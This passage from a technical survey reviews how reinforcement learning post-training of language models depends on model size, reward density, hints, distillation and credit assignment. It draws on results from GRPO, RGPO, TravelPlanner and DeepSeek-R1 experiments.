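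To describe how quickly each model improved, they fitted a formula to its failure rate L, the share of test problems it got wrong:

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

N is the number of parameters and X is the amount of training, measured as either computation or data. E(N) sets the height of the curve, and k(N) is the learning speed. Each tenfold increase in training multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−k). A second formula relates the learning speed to model size:

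k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Learning speed, k, rises with model size towards a maximum, Kmax, and reaches half that maximum at size N0. For the base models, with training measured as computation, Kmax is 0.135 and N0 is 13.1 billion parameters. Well below N0, k is almost proportional to size, so it is about five times as large at 3B as at 0.5B. The gains shrink at the top of the range, where going from 32B to 72B more than doubles the size but raises k by only 19%, from 0.096 to 0.114.

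Both formulas fit the data closely, and the same form also fits Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. The levelling-off point is less certain, because Tan and colleagues tested no model larger than 72B and their estimates of N0 for Qwen2.5 range from about 12 to 28 billion, depending on the fit.

Larger models generally did better for the same amount of computation, but the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model early on. The 72B model uses 2.25 times as much computation per token, so for the same computation it has had less than half as much training. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) point out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that this problem affects every comparison at equal computation, because a larger model gets fewer rollouts and updates. The larger Qwen2.5 models also led when compared after the same number of training problems, which avoids the problem.

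### What the learning speed measures

Measuring progress by the failure rate makes small models seem to learn more slowly than they do. Raising accuracy from 5% to 10% doubles the number of right answers but cuts failures by only about 5%. Raising it from 50% to 55% increases right answers by only 10% but also cuts failures by 10%, so it counts as about twice as much progress when measured by k.

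The odds of success, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, give a fairer comparison. They are also a natural scale for this kind of training, since the ideal update described in *The Invisible Leash* multiplies the odds on a problem by a fixed factor. The table combines the fitted formula with the final scores to estimate what the last tenfold increase in computation achieved for each base model:

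| Model | k | Accuracy | Fall in failure rate | Rise in odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.005 | 5.9% → 7.0% | 1% | 19% |
| 1.5B | 0.014 | 8.7% → 11.6% | 3% | 37% |
| 3B | 0.025 | 13.3% → 18.2% | 6% | 45% |
| 7B | 0.047 | 26.2% → 33.8% | 10% | 44% |
| 14B | 0.070 | 35.4% → 45.0% | 15% | 49% |
| 32B | 0.096 | 42.6% → 54.0% | 20% | 58% |
| 72B | 0.114 | 48.9% → 60.7% | 23% | 62% |

From 3B to 14B, k almost triples, but the odds of success improve at nearly the same rate. Much of the apparent growth in learning speed therefore comes from the larger models' higher success rates.

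The 0.5B model learns slowly on either scale. Scarce successes could explain this, since at a success rate of 6%, more than 60% of groups of eight rollouts would contain only failures. But larger models also have better internal representations of mathematics, which could let them learn more from each success.

The choice of problems may also have favoured the larger models. Tan and colleagues ordered the training problems from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5 7B Instruct solved them. If each model had trained on problems matched to its own ability, k might have varied less with size. The researchers caution that the fitted values depend on the dataset and its difficulty.

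An alternative formula in the same paper separates how much a model can gain from how quickly it gains it. It divides the failure rate into a part that no model can remove, a part set by model size, and a part that training can remove. It also estimates how many training examples a model needs to remove half of that last part:

| Base model | Failure rate that training can remove | Examples needed to remove half of it |
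|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7 points | 5,110 |
| 7B | 19 points | 3,726 |
| 14B | 25 points | 4,555 |
| 32B | 33 points | 3,576 |
| 72B | 31 points | 5,862 |

According to this formula, larger models gain more from training, but the number of examples needed to get halfway to their limit shows no trend with size. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, treats k(N) as a measure of how efficiently a model approaches its ceiling, but these estimates suggest that k also reflects how much the model has to gain. The estimates are uncertain because each fit used only the first 30% of a training run. A small potential gain also does not prove that a model lacks capacity, because a model that rarely succeeds could stop improving early too.

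One of the paper's experiments bears more directly on the scarcity of successes. Tan and colleagues trained 7B models with 4, 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. Models trained with 32 reached the lowest failure rate for a given number of problems, but smaller groups worked better when computation was limited. If scarce successes slow small models down, larger groups should help a 0.5B or 1.5B model even more, but the researchers did not test this.

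### Crossing reward density with model size

Smaller models have both fewer early successes and less capacity, so comparing sizes under a single reward can show that small models gain less, but not why. Varying the reward as well as the size helps separate these two causes. If small models mainly lack successes, a dense reward, which gives partial credit to attempts that fall short, should help them most and narrow the gap with larger models. If they mainly lack capacity, the gap should remain.

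Two studies used this design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, restaurants and accommodation, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it meets every constraint, including common-sense rules and the user's requirements.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B. They began with supervised training on 1,198 successful examples from a much larger model. They then used GRPO with groups of eight and compared four rewards:

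- The sparse reward gives credit only for a fully successful plan.
- The category reward adds credit for meeting all the common-sense rules or all the user's requirements.
- The dense reward also gives credit for the share of constraints met in each category.
- The staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse by the end of training.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests:

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Gap between 1.5B and 7B |
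|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 12.8 points |
| Sparse reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 27.1 points |
| Category reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 28.8 points |
| Dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 29.7 points |
| Staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 22.1 points |

The dense reward did not narrow the gap between the 1.5B and 7B models. The staged reward narrowed it by five points compared with the sparse reward, but almost four of those points came from the 7B model scoring lower. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit most from staged rewards, but at 1.5B the staged reward beat the sparse one by only 1.1 points, which is within the sampling error of a 1,000-request test.

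The sparse reward probably worked so well because supervised training had already made some successes possible. Before supervised training, the 1.5B and 3B models solved none of the test requests. At a success rate of 6.9%, about 44% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, assuming every request is equally difficult. Training with the sparse reward then multiplied the odds of success by similar amounts, 6.9 at 1.5B and 6.3 at both 3B and 7B. The models' final scores therefore differ about as much as their different starting points would suggest.

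Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, got a very different result when they skipped supervised training. They trained 8B and 32B Qwen3 models with similar rewards, running each combination of model and reward five times. Although these models are larger, the 8B model had the problem usually attributed to small ones. Before training, it produced no valid plans on the test set, while the 32B model produced a valid plan 42% of the time and a fully successful one 0.6% of the time.

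| Reward | 8B | 32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.0% | 44.3% | 44.3 points |
| Category | 13.3% | 44.1% | 30.8 points |
| Dense | 39.9% | 42.3% | 2.4 points |
| Staged | 27.1% | 47.0% | 19.9 points |

All five 8B runs failed under the sparse reward, but with the dense reward the 8B model scored almost as well as the larger model. With longer training on the dense reward, the 8B model peaked at 56.4% and the larger model at 56.9%. The 8B model also needed 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger model's best score. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the 8B model's failure under the sparse reward.

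The two studies are consistent if reward density matters mainly when a model almost never succeeds. They differ in other ways that could matter. Zhu and colleagues gave no credit unless the plan followed a strict data format, whereas Wu and colleagues let the agent write in ordinary language and had another model convert the plan. Training the 1.5B model with sparse and dense rewards, both with and without the supervised stage, would be a more direct test.

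Results on mathematics fit the same explanation. Wilhelm and Kao trained a 3B model with several rewards and tested it on GSM8K and MATH-500, which it could already often solve. The best sparse-reward run averaged 70.8%, and the best dense-reward run averaged 70.2%.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer general questions by searching for information. They conclude that rewarding only exact matches with the reference answer is the wrong starting point for a model of that size. They tested only a small model, so their result does not show whether a larger one would have had less trouble.

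### Capacity and the remaining gap

Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of their smaller models to "fundamental capacity limits", but their comparison of training algorithms shows that the 1.5B model had not reached its limit. With the category reward, it scored 30.1% after GRPO and 37.5% after ARPO, which branches into extra attempts at points where the model's entropy is high. ARPO did not help the 3B model, which scored 47.5% with it and 48.2% with GRPO. The 7B model, trained with the dense reward, scored 58.3% with ARPO and 62.8% with GRPO.

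This pattern suggests that better exploration helps the smallest model most. However, DAPO, which discards groups whose rewards are all equal, raised the 1.5B model's score to 36.9%, almost as high as ARPO did. Such groups produce no update under GRPO anyway, and the researchers did not draw extra rollouts to replace them, so some of the benefit may come from giving the remaining groups more weight rather than from finding new behaviour.

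The choice of training requests also affected the result when model size stayed the same. The 3B model reached 49.9% when it trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when it trained on hard ones alone. Both runs used the staged reward, so early partial credit did not make up for the lack of easier requests.

The best 1.5B score on TravelPlanner is still more than 20 points behind the 7B model's, and none of these results show that a 1.5B model could close the gap. However, training lasted only about 155 updates, so the smaller model may still have been improving. Distilling the trained 7B model into the 1.5B model would be a stronger test of capacity.

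### Prior training can outweigh size

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* shows that comparing models by size can mislead when their training histories differ. Of the three models it covers, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, Nemotron-Mini 4B and DeepSeek-LLM 7B, the smallest started far ahead and gained the most. It had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training on GSM8K with groups of 16 raised its MATH-500 score from 70.8% to 75.7%, the 4B model's from 11.6% to 13.3%, and the 7B model's from 15.0% to 16.1%.

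Entropy did not consistently rise or fall with model size either. On GSM8K, it fell in all three models but stayed highest in the 1.5B model. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell sharply in the 4B model, fell more gradually in the 7B model, and remained high in the 1.5B model. Yet the 4B model was the most accurate on ARC, so higher entropy did not reliably mean better learning.

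The effect of group size also depended on the model. The 1.5B model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with groups of 4 and 75.7% with groups of 16. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, the 7B model scored 40.3% with groups of 4 but only 30.8% with groups of 16. The paper suggests that the 4B and 7B models gained little from larger groups because their rewards levelled off early. Most of the improvement on GSM8K came in about the first 500 updates, although rewards within groups continued to vary afterwards.

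On GSM8K, a right answer earned 2 points of reward, and formatting and other features could earn another 1.7 even if the answer was wrong. This may explain why the 7B model earned the highest reward while the 1.5B model was the most accurate.

The 1.5B model also wrote 450 to 500 tokens per response, close to the limit of 512, while the other two averaged 150 to 180. Its "completion clipped ratio" stayed high, which the paper interprets as a sign that GRPO's clipping rule was limiting the updates. But common training software uses that name for the share of responses that reach the length limit. If the measure has its usual meaning here, the 1.5B model lost some reward because its responses were cut off.

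In this study, training on programming tasks lowered the 4B model's score on APPS, a set of coding problems, from 8.8% to 6.3%. When the researchers restricted training to certain parts of the network and doubled the reward for correct code, the model reached 11.8%. Because the model's size was the same in both cases, the earlier decline came from the training recipe rather than from a limit on what a 4B model can represent.

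Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled prior training directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, gave them supervised examples of reasoning, and then trained some of these sizes on puzzles with GRPO. A model earned a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. Models that had seen more games also improved faster.

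The same pattern appeared when Shen and colleagues kept the size fixed. They took versions of a 1B language model from several points in its initial training on mathematical text, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens, and applied reinforcement learning to each. The versions with more initial training improved faster and reached higher scores, so learning speed can vary greatly between models of the same size.

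The smaller chess models also showed no sign of losing more variety during training than larger ones. In the smallest model trained with reinforcement learning, which had 20 million parameters, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly. In the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly.

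## Supplying successes the small model cannot find

Comparing models of different sizes cannot fully separate the effects of scarce successes from those of low capacity. A more direct test is to keep the model the same, supply successes it would not have found alone, and check whether it improves.

A fair test has to score the model without help, since almost any model does better when given half the solution. The help given during training should also make successes easier to find without teaching anything new, because otherwise the new knowledge could explain an improvement. Most experiments meet the first condition, but few meet the second.

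### Hints when every attempt fails

In *GHPO*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave hints only on problems where all eight of a model's attempts had failed. They added the first quarter of a reference solution to the prompt. For problems that remained unsolved, they increased this to half and then three quarters in later stages. One such problem asked how many whole-number lengths the third side of a triangle can have if the other two sides are 5 and 7. They turned hints off for the first 20 updates so that formatting errors would not make easy problems look hard.

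The arithmetic of step reliability shows why a partial solution helps so much. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.90:

| Share of the solution revealed | Steps left | Success rate | Chance that all 8 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.5% | 0.89 |
| 25% | 30 | 4% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 20 | 12% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 10 | 35% | 0.03 |

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of about 900,000 competition problems, and it failed to solve 52% of them. They infer that smaller models would get no reward on an even larger share, but they did not measure this. In their training runs, also at 7B, about 60% of the problems in a batch still needed hints even in later stages.

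Hints raised the 7B base model's final average over six benchmarks from 39.8% to 44.2% when it trained on 8,890 problems of medium difficulty. When it trained on a harder set of 18,300 problems, they raised the average from 40.9% to 44.2%. If scarce successes were the main obstacle, hints should have helped more on the harder set, but they helped less. About 70% of the gain from the medium set came from two benchmarks, a set of science questions and a competition with only 40 problems.

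Ordinary GRPO had already raised the average on the harder set from 32.4% to 40.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from problems that a model can sometimes solve, even when they are a minority.

### How much models learn without hints

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, began by measuring how much models learn from outcome rewards alone. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 3B, 7B, 32B and 72B with GRPO on mathematics, science and programming. Each model learned to solve about a quarter of the test problems it had originally failed, which numbered 3,195 for the 0.5B model and 1,532 for the 72B model.

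At every size, the untrained model could already solve most of the newly solved problems within 16 attempts. The rest count as "capability gain", which was largest in relative terms for the 0.5B model. The untrained models could probably have solved some of these problems with more attempts, because a model with a 5% success rate fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The smallest model's unsolved problems were also easier on average than the largest model's. Even so, the results do not suggest that small models are unusually bad at turning occasional successes into reliable ones.

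Nath and colleagues then tested hints on a 7B model specialised in mathematics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turned human-written solutions into hints that suggested an approach without giving the steps. When every attempt at a problem failed, the model made the same number of attempts again with the hint. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent, without hints and with them:

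| Model and length limit | Single-attempt accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4,000 tokens | 49.3 → 51.0 | 67.1 → 70.2 |
| 7B, 8,000 tokens | 49.3 → 49.6 | 68.4 → 72.2 |
| 32B, 8,000 tokens | 52.9 → 56.3 | 71.8 → 74.1 |

With the longer limit, the 7B model gained almost nothing in single-attempt accuracy, while the 32B model gained more than three points. If hints mainly made up for small size, the 7B model should have gained more, although neither model is small. The runs with hints also sampled extra rollouts on failed problems, which may explain part of the improvement.

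Giving a hint on every problem was harmful. It left the 7B model at 41.0%, barely above its 38.4% before training.

Successes that depend on a hint are also hard to learn from. To improve performance on the bare problem, Nath and colleagues weighted each token by its probability without the hint, divided by its probability with the hint. A solution that the model would almost never write unaided therefore gets a small weight. In their analysis, the extra improvement from hints on one problem is proportional to:

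(1 − p)^k × p × average advantage of the hinted rollouts

If the advantage stays the same and the number of attempts, k, is 8, a hint's benefit is greatest when the success rate without it, p, is about 11%. At 0.1%, the benefit is more than 40 times smaller. Under this rule, hints help most on problems the model could have solved with a few more attempts.

### When guidance raises the chance of a success

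Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, work out when it pays to spend rollouts on hints. Suppose a model makes K attempts without a hint, each with success rate p, and K′ attempts with one, each with success rate s. The chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^K′

If all K + K′ attempts go without a hint, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^(K + K′). Giving hints on some of the attempts raises the chance exactly when s is greater than p. For example, if p is 1% and s is 20%, four attempts with hints and four without find at least one success 61% of the time, while eight without hints do so 8% of the time. But if a hint contains errors or describes a method that the model can't follow, the attempts that use it are wasted.

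RGPO, the algorithm from Phan and colleagues, uses a hinted solution only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt at the same problem. The model is then trained by supervised learning to produce that solution without the hint, which gives a large update even if the solution was very unlikely before. For a simplified model with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that the expected training time grows with log(1/p), provided that strong hints work often enough. For ordinary GRPO, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Razin and colleagues proved a similar contrast between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

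During training, RGPO reveals one more piece of the solution after a round in which every attempt fails, and removes one after a round with any success. With four attempts per round, hints tend to shrink once more than about 16% of attempts succeed.

A simulation shows what the filter and the changing hints contribute. Each hard problem required four decisions on which the untrained policy had no preference for the right choice. The same eight types of decision recurred across problems, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of them. Phan and colleagues tested each method on new hard problems without hints:

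| Training method | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| Imitating the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| Always showing the whole solution | about 1%, the chance level |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted solutions per run. These were enough because the simulation ensures that each lesson applies to many problems, which may not be true in real mathematics. The model that always saw the whole solution learned to copy the answer.

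The tests on Qwen2.5 3B are the most relevant to small models. Two of the rival methods are LUFFY, which includes a stronger model's solutions among the rollouts, and HINT, which gives general advice instead of parts of a solution.

| Training | Average of four mathematics benchmarks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 19.7% | 44.0% |
| GHPO | 19.7% | 42.2% |
| LUFFY | 18.6% | 40.0% |
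| HINT | 21.8% | 48.6% |
| RGPO | 26.8% | 55.2% |

RGPO drew four hinted and four unhinted rollouts per problem, so extra sampling does not explain its lead. That lead shows that the 3B model could represent a better policy than GRPO had found. But supplying successes is not enough by itself, and how the model learns from them matters at least as much. In the same table, GHPO gave no advantage at this size and LUFFY did slightly worse than GRPO.

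The GRPO baseline also looks weak. It scored 44.0% on MATH-500, while Wang and colleagues got 56.6% from GRPO with a 0.5B model, so a better-tuned baseline might have closed much of the gap.

In a separate test on questions with images, RGPO helped a 2B model more than a 7B one. The 2B model reached GRPO's final score in about a third as many updates. This difference between model sizes fits the scarcity explanation better than the results at 7B and 32B do.

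### Separating exploration from knowledge

A reference solution makes successes easier to find, but it may also show the model a method it did not know. Leaving the supplied text out of training is one way to limit this second effect. In *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), the model continues from part of a correct solution, and the training rewards only what the model writes. The model also practises on the original problems, and its improvement on the problems with partial solutions carries over to them. The method applies an idea analysed by Foster and colleagues, that restarting from partial responses can make the search far easier. The correct solutions were poor targets for imitation because they were too unlike the model's own writing.

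*POPE* (2026) describes a similar method that mixes hard problems with an equal number of hinted versions of the same problems. It also reports that in ordinary training, a model can become worse at solving hard problems as it starts to solve some easy ones. This resembles the "winner-take-all" pattern found by Nguyen and colleagues. Hints on hard problems may therefore help partly by preventing this decline.

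Nath and colleagues compared two uses of the same human-written solutions. Supervised training on them raised the 7B model's average from 38.4% to 40.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 58.1% to 53.8%. Reinforcement learning with hints drawn from those solutions reached an average of 51.0% and a pass@16 of 70.2%. Most of that difference came from reinforcement learning itself, which reached 49.3% and 67.1% without hints. Still, the comparison shows that a model can learn little from copying many correct solutions.

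A stricter test of hints is to take them from a model that often cannot solve the problems itself. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), GPT-4o mini suggests strategies to a 4B Qwen3 model. GPT-4o mini failed to solve about a third of 200 sampled training problems, even with 16 attempts at each. The 4B model still averaged 43.8% across benchmarks after training with these suggestions. It averaged 41.5% when it trained with the opening part of a correct solution instead, even taking the best of five hint lengths separately for each benchmark.

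This suggests that prompting a model to try different approaches can help even without the right answer. But GPT-4o mini could solve the other two thirds of the problems at least once, so its knowledge may also have contributed useful ideas. Hints written only by the 4B model would be a cleaner test.

### Distillation from a stronger model

Distillation supplies far more successes than hints do, since the student trains on complete solutions and doesn't need to find any for itself. In the comparison at 32B in *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 updates but finished behind distillation on every benchmark:

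| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

On AIME, the distilled model scored higher with one attempt than the other model did with a vote over 64 attempts. The gap is therefore too large to explain by unreliable answers from a model that usually knows the method.

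DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation, but its own results for smaller models are mixed. The early 7B run failed, while a later 7B run, which started from a model specialised in mathematics and lasted about 10,000 updates, finished well ahead of GPT-4o. Size alone cannot explain the difference, and the later model's training in mathematics probably gave it enough early successes to learn from.

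Distillation also gives the small model knowledge from its teacher, so better results from distillation do not show that poor exploration was the obstacle. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* attributes the distilled 7B model's wider coverage to new reasoning patterns learned from its teacher. If the base model lacked those patterns, better exploration alone might never have found them.

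*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* compared distillation with reinforcement learning using the same questions for both, and mostly a 14B teacher that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation usually led to lower single-attempt accuracy than reinforcement learning, but it raised pass@k more at large k. For models of up to 3B parameters, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

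That last result is good evidence that small models benefit from extra coverage. Distillation let them solve more problems at least occasionally, and outcome rewards then made those solutions reliable. Reinforcement learning after distillation is therefore a fairer measure of what a small model can achieve than either stage alone.

### A teacher's score for every token

Ordinary distillation has a weakness that grows with the distance between teacher and student. The student practises continuing the teacher's text, but at test time it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by letting the student write the rollout. The teacher then scores each token the student chose:

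score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

A token that the student gave a probability of 0.10 and the teacher 0.50 scores +1.6, so the update makes it more probable. One that the student gave 0.40 and the teacher 0.01 scores −3.7. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, but on-policy distillation still scores every token in it. The student therefore no longer needs to find a success, and each token gets its own score instead of sharing one reward. If on-policy distillation improves the student, either change or both could be responsible.

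The teacher can be the same model as the student, but with the solution in its prompt, which is called self-distillation. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) shows why a teacher that solves more problems can still make its student worse. A teacher that can see the answer may write it down without working through the problem, and its scores then push the student towards a shortcut that the student can't use without seeing the answer. The teacher's scores can also become unreliable once the student's text contains an error.

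They derive the condition under which the scores push the student in the same direction as the true reward would. One teacher that meets it gives each next token a probability proportional to:

student's probability × e^(advantage / β)

The advantage is how much the token raises the student's expected reward, and β controls how far the teacher can depart from the student. A token that starts a good solution gets no extra probability if the student usually fails to complete that solution.

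The true advantages are not available in practice, so the method trains the teacher and student together. The teacher is rewarded for right answers and penalized for diverging from the student. On MATH, this method matched GRPO's accuracy while generating 13 times fewer tokens, although the student received no reward for its own answers. Combining that reward with the teacher's detailed scores put the student ahead of GRPO, which uses outcome rewards alone, by 4.2 percentage points on MATH and 9.9 on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks in everyday apps.

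Scoring the student's tokens is less useful when the teacher and student differ greatly, because a low score does not indicate which token would be better. The method in *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) trains the student towards the token that the teacher would have chosen at that point. The weight on this guidance falls steadily during training until only the outcome reward remains. Strong guidance is useful early on but can later stop the student from exploring if it stays rigid.

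### Teachers that are too strong for the student

Small students sometimes learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one, a problem known as the learnability gap. A strong model's solutions may skip steps or use a style that a small model has trouble reproducing. LUFFY's low score with the 3B model is consistent with this. Some methods try to choose more suitable solutions. *More Than One Teacher* (2025) uses solutions from several teachers when the student's own attempts fail, and prioritizes those the student understands best.

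*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* describes a 7B teacher model trained to write explanations that a student model can follow. The teacher sees both the problem and its solution, and only has to explain how to get from one to the other. It earns a high reward when its explanation makes the solution probable under the student model. It is penalized for steps to which the student assigns low probability given only the problem and the explanation so far. Without this penalty, the teacher could earn a high reward just by repeating the answer.

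Students learned more from these explanations than from edited solutions by much larger reasoning models. The table gives their averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond:

| Student | Training examples | Solutions from larger models | Explanations from the 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 42.4% | 47.4% |
| 7B | 17,000 | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32B | 1,000 | 65.6% | 71.4% |
| 32B | 17,000 | 71.5% | 73.2% |

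The results show that the strongest problem-solver is not always the best teacher. They are little evidence that smaller students are more sensitive to the choice of teacher, since the 32B student gained slightly more than the 7B student with 1,000 examples and slightly less with 17,000. A very strong teacher can work well for a small student given enough training data, as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model showed.

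## Denser rewards, finer credit and easier problems

Three other changes to training, unlike hints and distillation, show the model no solutions. Denser rewards give partial credit to failed attempts, which tests whether small models stall because full successes are too rare. Finer credit keeps the final-answer reward but divides it unevenly among the steps, which tests whether models learn poorly because the reward goes to the wrong steps. Adding easier problems lets the model succeed more often without changing the reward or the algorithm, so it also tests whether successes are too rare.

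### Partial credit for near misses

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to write one particular film quotation of 14 words, which begins "life is like a box of chocolates". The task is artificial, but it allowed them to measure how probable the target behaviour was before training. Their sparse reward paid only for the complete quotation. Their dense reward was:

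reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. A response that stops after "chocolates" lacks 36 of the quotation's 68 characters, so it scores 0.47 instead of 0.

They also trained a 7B model on a single AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. For the dense reward, a 32B model checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The right answer, 117, earned 1. The answer 118, which counts the pair (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. The table shows how often each model succeeded:

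| Model and task | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, quotation | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, quotation | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2 7B, quotation | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, quotation | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Dense rewards helped models learn behaviour that was rare before training, but not behaviour that never appeared. The 8B model never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts before training, and neither reward changed that. Models first trained to avoid the target also stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the base model, but in all their successful runs, the model already produced the target at least 0.3% of the time before training. A larger model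 did not do better, since the 1.7B model learned the quotation about half the time.

The AIME result has two caveats. The sparse-reward run may only have needed longer, since Qwen2 7B learned the quotation with a sparse reward from a similar starting rate, after about 40 updates of little progress. The milestones came from someone who knew how to solve the problem, so the reward carried information about the solution even though the model never read it.

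Partial credit can also create a new place to get stuck, as the format reward did in Countdown. After first learning to avoid the answer 117, the 7B model reached an average reward of about 0.6 under the milestone scores but never gave the right answer. Answering 118 earns 0.6, as does reaching all five milestones without the right answer, so the model had probably settled on a policy that completes almost the whole solution.

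One way around this is to withdraw the partial credit once learning has started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks on which no sampled attempt passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started, but progress soon levelled off. After a switch to an all-or-nothing reward, the model spent about 450 updates with a full success rate below 1%, then improved until it solved the tasks reliably. Learning can therefore start without any full successes, provided that some failed attempts earn more than others and the higher-scoring ones lead towards a solution. Edit distance may not have met the second condition for the 8B model, because a long, unrelated response can score higher just by getting shorter.

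Earlier work found little benefit from dense rewards. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B and 13B on GSM8K with PPO. After supervised training, the models solved 41% and 48% of the problems. Outcome rewards raised these scores to 44% and 51%. Adding credit for steps that matched a reference solution gave 43% and 50%, and lowered pass@96 by six points at 7B and four at 13B. The researchers suspect that this credit tied the models too closely to the reference solutions.

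These models already succeeded often, so they had little need of partial credit. But dense rewards also failed to beat outcome rewards when the models had no supervised training and started at 5% and 3%. Outcome rewards raised them to 32% and 41%, while step scores from a learned reward model raised them to 29% and 39%. A few successes per hundred attempts seem to have been enough for outcome rewards to work on these problems.

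Havrilla and colleagues also found little exploration beyond the starting model. A 7B model with half the supervised training had a pass@96 of 76%, and PPO with outcome rewards reached 77% to 80%. In their experiments, larger models explored more diversely and gained more from training, whereas larger Qwen3 base models gave fewer distinct answers. Some of Havrilla and colleagues' comparisons counted distinct correct solutions, which favours accurate models.

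### Estimating a step's value by restarting from it

An algorithm can estimate how much a step changed the chance of success by resetting to the points just before and after it, letting the model write several new continuations from each, and averaging their final rewards. Each average is the estimated value of that point, and:

credit for a step = value after the step − value before it

VinePPO, one of the algorithms that Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested on a small model in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, credits each step with the change in success rate between continuations from before the step and continuations from after it. If one of four continuations succeeds from before the step and three of four succeed from after it, the step gets a credit of +0.5.

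The estimates are much better when success is likely. Suppose again that a problem takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.90. A correct first step raises the chance of success from 1.48% to 1.64%. To make the sampling error as small as that difference, the algorithm would need about 11,000 continuations from each point. A fatal mistake at the first step lowers the chance from 1.48% to zero, and matching that difference takes about 67 continuations. A correct last step raises the chance from 90% to 100%, and nine continuations are enough.

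*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) saves rollouts by resetting to only one point. Its method, SRPO, draws four ordinary rollouts, takes a failed one and asks the model itself to find the first wrong step. SRPO resets to just before that step and draws four continuations. GRPO's formula compares the four continuations with one another, and the update changes only the probability of the new text, because the text before the reset is the same in all of them. A second method, RRPO, picks the reset point at random.

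They tested these methods on 7B and 14B models, using ten benchmarks. Random resets did about as well as ordinary GRPO. SRPO had the best score on six benchmarks at 7B and seven at 14B, with the same number of rollouts per problem. On programming tasks, the 7B model learned two to three times faster with SRPO than with GRPO. The gains on other subjects are harder to interpret. At 14B, SRPO averaged 45.5% on physics questions and GRPO averaged 26.9%, but SRPO's score varied by about 12 points between runs. On olympiad problems like those in training, the 14B model scored 26.0% before training, slightly higher than it did after training with either method.

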